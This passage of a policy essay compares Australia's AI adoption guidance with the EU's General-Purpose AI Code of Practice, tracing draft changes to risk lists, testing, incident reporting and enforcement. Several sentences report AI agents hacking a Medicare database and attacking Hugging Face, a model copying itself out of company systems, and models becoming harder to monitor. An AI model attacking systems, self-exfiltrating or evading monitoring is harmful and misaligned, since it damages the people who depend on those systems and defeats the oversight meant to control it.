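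That argument supports Foundations but gives little reason to weaken the tests in Implementation Practices. According to the same summary, technical experts and companies further ahead with AI found the old standard a useful framework, and Implementation Practices is meant for them. Once small businesses had the ten-page Foundations, the centre could have kept the pass marks for everyone else. Its recorded reasons include removing redundant language, but a rule that a system must pass its tests before deployment is not redundant.

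It is unknown whether the change increased uptake, because the survey came out two months before the guidance and there seem to be no comparable figures for 2026.

Organisations may also pick the wrong version. The 2025 edition of Foundations sorts readers mainly by how far they have got with AI, but a business new to AI may start with a high-risk use. The current web version, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption*, is clearer and directs anyone with a high-risk use to the longer text. Little else has changed. The centre reissued Implementation Practices in July 2026 with the same headings and had still not corrected the clause numbers in its table.

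### The end of the mandatory guardrails

Unlike the 2024 standard, the new guidance does not mention the proposed mandatory guardrails. The government abandoned those guardrails in its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, six weeks after the guidance. Under the plan, Australia would instead rely on its existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, and update them where necessary. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a commentary by the law firm MinterEllison, describes a light-touch approach "seemingly designed to accelerate investment and innovation".

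Critics saw the decision as a retreat. The article *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, published by the University of Melbourne, called it out of step with other countries and with public opinion, since more than 75% of Australians wanted AI regulation. Greens senator David Shoebridge said Australians deserved "real protections, not glib assurances", according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*.

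They were criticising the plan, but the guidance fits the same reading. The old standard was partly meant to prepare companies for a law, and it said that their records might be used in compulsory assessments. Once ministers lost interest in the law, there was less reason to ask companies for proof that an outside assessor could check. This could explain some of the cuts just as well as the wish for simplicity does. However, the centre began work on the new version in late 2024, when the mandatory guardrails were still government policy. The register of AI systems is also still meant to support "future conformance assessments".

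The plan did provide A$30 million for an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI and share information about its risks. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reports that the institute was still recruiting in March 2026 and that the government had scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts.

### Mandatory rules return

The light-touch policy lasted less than a year. In July 2026 the government announced an Office of AI and new "Australian Standards for AI", which it intends to put into law in early 2027. According to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026), the first proposals cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and set safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training the most advanced models.

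In June an OpenAI agent hacked a database belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. AI companies will have to report security breaches, and advanced models will face independent checks (*Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) links these measures to the Medicare attack. As with Colonial Pipeline in the United States, binding rules followed an incident that voluntary guidance had not prevented.

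The 2024 proposal, which the government abandoned, would have covered high-risk uses of AI by ordinary businesses. The 2026 measures mainly concern the most advanced models and the data centres behind them, so they do little for a job applicant whom shortlisting software unfairly rejects. A privacy rule that takes effect on 10 December 2026 helps slightly more, by requiring organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. For most other matters, the 2025 guidance remains the main reference for responsible use, according to Sibenco's legal commentary *AI ethics*.

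The case partly supports the idea that adoption arguments weaken a standard's provisions on third-party harm. The government rewrote the text to increase uptake and dropped the requirement to pass tests before deployment, but it did not weaken people's ability to challenge AI systems. The case counts against the idea for severe risk, where the new text has more requirements than the old one, at least for developers.

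## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Unlike Australia's guidance, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is backed by law. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it sets out a way to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes on companies such as OpenAI and Google. One of the Act's stated purposes is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. Even so, the code's requirements on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control remained through three drafts and the final text, while its coverage of discrimination became weaker.

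### What the law requires and what signing gains

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their products. Every provider of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the providers of these models must:

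- test them, including by trying to get around their safeguards
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the models and the computers they run on from attack.

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do any of this, so the code does. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it another way. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and may take their commitments into account when setting fines.

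Following the code gives less legal protection than following a European standard cited in the Official Journal, because following such a standard creates a presumption of compliance. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

Like Canada's legislators, the drafters had less to gain from lighter requirements, because a company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey Article 55. They did have some reason to want signatures, because the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, would have to separately examine the methods of each company that didn't sign.

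### How the list of risks changed

The drafters published their first version in November 2024, as Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It listed six risks that every signatory would treat as systemic. By July 2025 there were four:

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
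| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Depends on the company's analysis |
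| Privacy and other fundamental rights | Optional | To be considered | Optional | Depends on the company's analysis |

Privacy was never on the compulsory list. In the December draft, signatories had to consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for additional systemic risks, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, but did not have to treat them the same way as cyberattacks. The large change came in March, when discrimination moved to the optional list. That list, which Tech Policy Press reproduces, also included major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, which can be severe but had also been optional in November.

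The final text gives fundamental rights more weight than the March draft did. Its part on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute publishes in a web edition as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to analyse the four compulsory risks. They must also list other risks that could be systemic, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide for themselves which of these their model poses.

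Suppose employers use a model to rank job applicants and it favours men. Under the November draft, the developer would have had to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. Under the July text, the developer has to consider the problem but could conclude that the bias isn't a systemic risk, for instance because much weaker models have it too. It would then have no further duties on discrimination under this chapter.

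### The drafters' reason and the objections

The drafters seem to have had a legal reason. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs wrote that the core of the Act's definition is a risk "specific to capabilities that match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A model that can help design a virus fits this definition, because weaker models can't. Discrimination fits less well, since a simple program can discriminate on a large scale. The statement doesn't mention discrimination, so this link is an inference, but critics of the March draft also blamed a narrow reading of the Act.

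The critics had a good legal argument of their own. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers effects on fundamental rights. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, lists harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. Some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act agreed. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, said that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention" and called the change "dangerous, undemocratic".

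The optional list would also have weakened other parts of the code. A joint letter from civil society groups (CDT, 2025) warned that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company had selected. The company could also refuse to give businesses using its model any information about the optional risks it had left out.

WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, thought the March changes were meant "to lessen the burden" on developers, which would be close to an adoption argument. The drafters said they had simplified the March draft, but they didn't give simplification as a reason for moving discrimination.

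Some of the same groups had objected to the emphasis on severe risks from the beginning. CDT (2024) complained that the November list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a commentary on the same draft, argued that work on speculative risks could leave too few resources for better-documented ones. The worry about priorities is reasonable, but a lack of past cases is weak evidence that a long-tail risk is small. Loss of control looked much less theoretical after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

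A defender of the final list could argue that the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, address discrimination better. An employer has records of who was rejected, whereas a model's developer may not know that employers are using it to rank applicants. However, the EU has since postponed those rules until December 2027.

### Testing, incidents and security

The code's duties on severe risk mostly became more specific, and several became stricter:

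| Duty | November 2024 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" independent testing, as appropriate | Required, with two exceptions | Stricter |
| Reporting incidents | Without undue delay, including near misses | Within 2 to 15 days, but no separate reports of near misses | Stricter on timing, narrower in scope |
| Protection against theft | In proportion to the risk, with examples of measures | A stated security goal, with listed measures or equivalents | Stricter |
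| Going ahead with a model | Possible on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis | Only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Stricter |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before release | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Looser |
| Publishing safety documents | The documents themselves, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary | Looser |

A company can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as an existing one that has met the code's criteria, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must justify using either exception in its report to the AI Office. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and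 it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

This is much firmer than the American AI 800-1, whose second draft only suggested considering a red team's independence. It also goes beyond the wording of Article 55, which requires testing but doesn't specify that outsiders must do it.

The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm:

- **Two days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
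- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The shortest deadlines are for the incidents most likely to hurt large numbers of people. But losing separate reports on near misses matters, because near misses are often the only warning of a rare disaster. Companies must still consider near misses in their own risk assessments and include any relevant patterns when they report a serious incident.

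Security requirements became stricter and then somewhat looser. In the March draft, companies had to meet at least the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which means being able to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In July, they could define their own goal, as long as it covered insiders, non-government outsiders and any other attackers they expected. They must still explain how their measures meet that goal. Models weaker than one that anyone can download are exempt, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

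The looser deadline for safety reports is the clearest case of deployment concerns affecting a requirement. The code lets companies send the report late "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". They must first give the AI Office an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and the office must consider them to be acting in good faith. The practical loss is fairly small, but the public could be using a model for up to three weeks before the regulator sees its full test results.

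Concern about the burden on companies probably also contributed to the change in publication. The November draft contained a proposal to publish the safety documents and questions about how burdensome this would be and whether the burden could be reduced. The AI Office still receives the full versions, but outside researchers have less to check.

As under NIST's framework, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. But the code requires it to define measurable levels of capability for each of the four compulsory risks, add a safety margin and justify its choices to the AI Office. The AI Office can therefore challenge a limit it finds too lax, which nobody can do under NIST's framework.

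### Who took part

About 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, researchers, campaigners and governments, took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the November and December drafts drew 354 and 336. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interest in the outcome. The office's lawyers advised them.

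Critics complained that large American developers had privileged access and too much influence on the final text. The chairs held separate workshops for model providers, and the November draft drew on one of them. In March the chairs were still planning additional workshops for civil society groups and for businesses that build on the models.

Providers had better access, but it is harder to tell how they used it. Consulting them made sense because only the developers could say whether some of the proposed tests were practical. If they tried to remove severe risks from the list, they failed. The looser publication rules support the complaint better, since companies usually prefer to disclose less.

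Civil society groups took part in the drafting. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) belonged to three of the four working groups and warned that the March draft moved away from the spirit of the Act. The July text restored a duty to look for risks to fundamental rights. The public record doesn't show whether the groups' objections caused that change, but the timing is consistent with it.

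### What kept the severe risks in

The Act's wording partly explains the code's content. Article 55 requires testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security, so the drafters had to cover all four. The recital that mentions discrimination also mentions weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, but only some of these examples stayed on the compulsory list. The chairs' reading of the definition, rather than the recital, explains that selection, because it favours risks that arise from unusually advanced capabilities.

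The small number of companies affected probably mattered as well. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In the first two drafts, they warned that if many more models and providers were covered, the rules might have to change significantly, for example with more detailed tiers that focused on the models with the largest systemic risks. Google can afford a rule that costs €5 million a year, but the same rule would bankrupt a small business of the kind Australia wanted to reach.

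The chairs held this assumption so strongly that they asked the Commission to narrow the Act's scope in practice. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold or using other criteria. This would keep the requirements strict by applying them to fewer companies. That tradeoff is sensible if the largest models cause nearly all the severe risk, but it could leave out a smaller model that turns out to be very good at biology.

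The chairs' independence may also have helped, though we can't know what other chairs would have written. Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical safeguards, is a prominent AI researcher who has often warned about losing control of AI. No chair stood to lose money from strict rules, whereas industry held about half the seats in the group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Independence doesn't guarantee protection against every harm, since the same chairs took discrimination off the compulsory list.

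The companies' existing safety policies made the requirements easier to accept. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had policies on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the November draft drew on safety commitments that leading companies had made earlier that year. A developer that already tests for dangerous capabilities loses little by promising to do so. But the drafters didn't simply copy these policies. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks its policy tracked in April 2025, but manipulation was still on the code's compulsory list in July.

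The law and the small number of companies are the best-supported explanations, because the drafters cited both when explaining their choices. The two may also work together, since drafters have little reason to worry that a strict text will drive companies away when those companies are few and rich and have a binding legal duty.

The drafters also gave some support to taking long-tail risks seriously. The final text invokes the *precautionary principle*, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to ignore a possible serious harm, especially for systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed because there isn't enough data. This is the opposite of the American centre's later focus on "demonstrable" risks.

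### Signatories and Meta's refusal

By August 2025 the Commission had listed more than two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. It argued that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would slow the development and deployment of advanced AI in Europe. Meta was objecting to a strict text on adoption grounds, but the text was already final. Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from Article 55 of the Act.

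Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said other parts of the code, particularly those on copyright, were harmful to innovation. This is only one company, but its choice suggests that companies can be put off a standard by requirements other than those on severe risk. Copyright rules can affect the cost of training every model, while a company may expect never to trigger the strictest safety rules.

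It is hard to say how much signing the code changed what developers did, because most of the large ones would have had to do similar work under the Act anyway, and several were already doing some of it. The code's main effect may have been to give the AI Office a common set of promises to check.

### Enforcement and amendments

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

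Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission unit evaluating models had only 36 staff as enforcement began. The code's chairs had supported a target of 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

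The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He works for a firm that represents model providers and describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Companies developing some of the most advanced models received questions about how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

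In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about that year's safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions closely match the code's chapter on severe risk.

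The same newsletter describes an open letter from three policy organisations, supported by some members of the European Parliament and AI researchers. The organisations wanted the Commission to escalate if necessary from requests for information to its own tests, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needs to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. A developer that understates its model's abilities might otherwise avoid the strictest safeguards.

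By early December, the only reported enforcement was requests for information. The Commission was still working on the procedure for fines. An October draft would give it five years to act, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). It is therefore too early to tell whether legal backing makes companies follow the code more carefully than they would a purely voluntary one.

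The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the changes mainly concerned other rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented, from 2 December 2026. The March 2025 draft of the code had left both kinds of image on its optional list.

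The Commission still justifies these rules partly by their effect on adoption. It says the Act gives people and businesses "greater confidence in the technology", and in October its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued that regulation can build the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Neither statement came with a proposal to weaken the code's duties on severe risk. The chairs recommended reviewing the code about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

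The code's treatment of severe risk is evidence against the idea that adoption arguments weaken a standard, although a purely voluntary text without the code's legal backing might have fared worse. The evidence on third-party harm is inconclusive. The code's protection against discrimination became weaker, and the best-supported explanation is the drafters' reading of the Act, but they may also have wanted to reduce the burden on developers.
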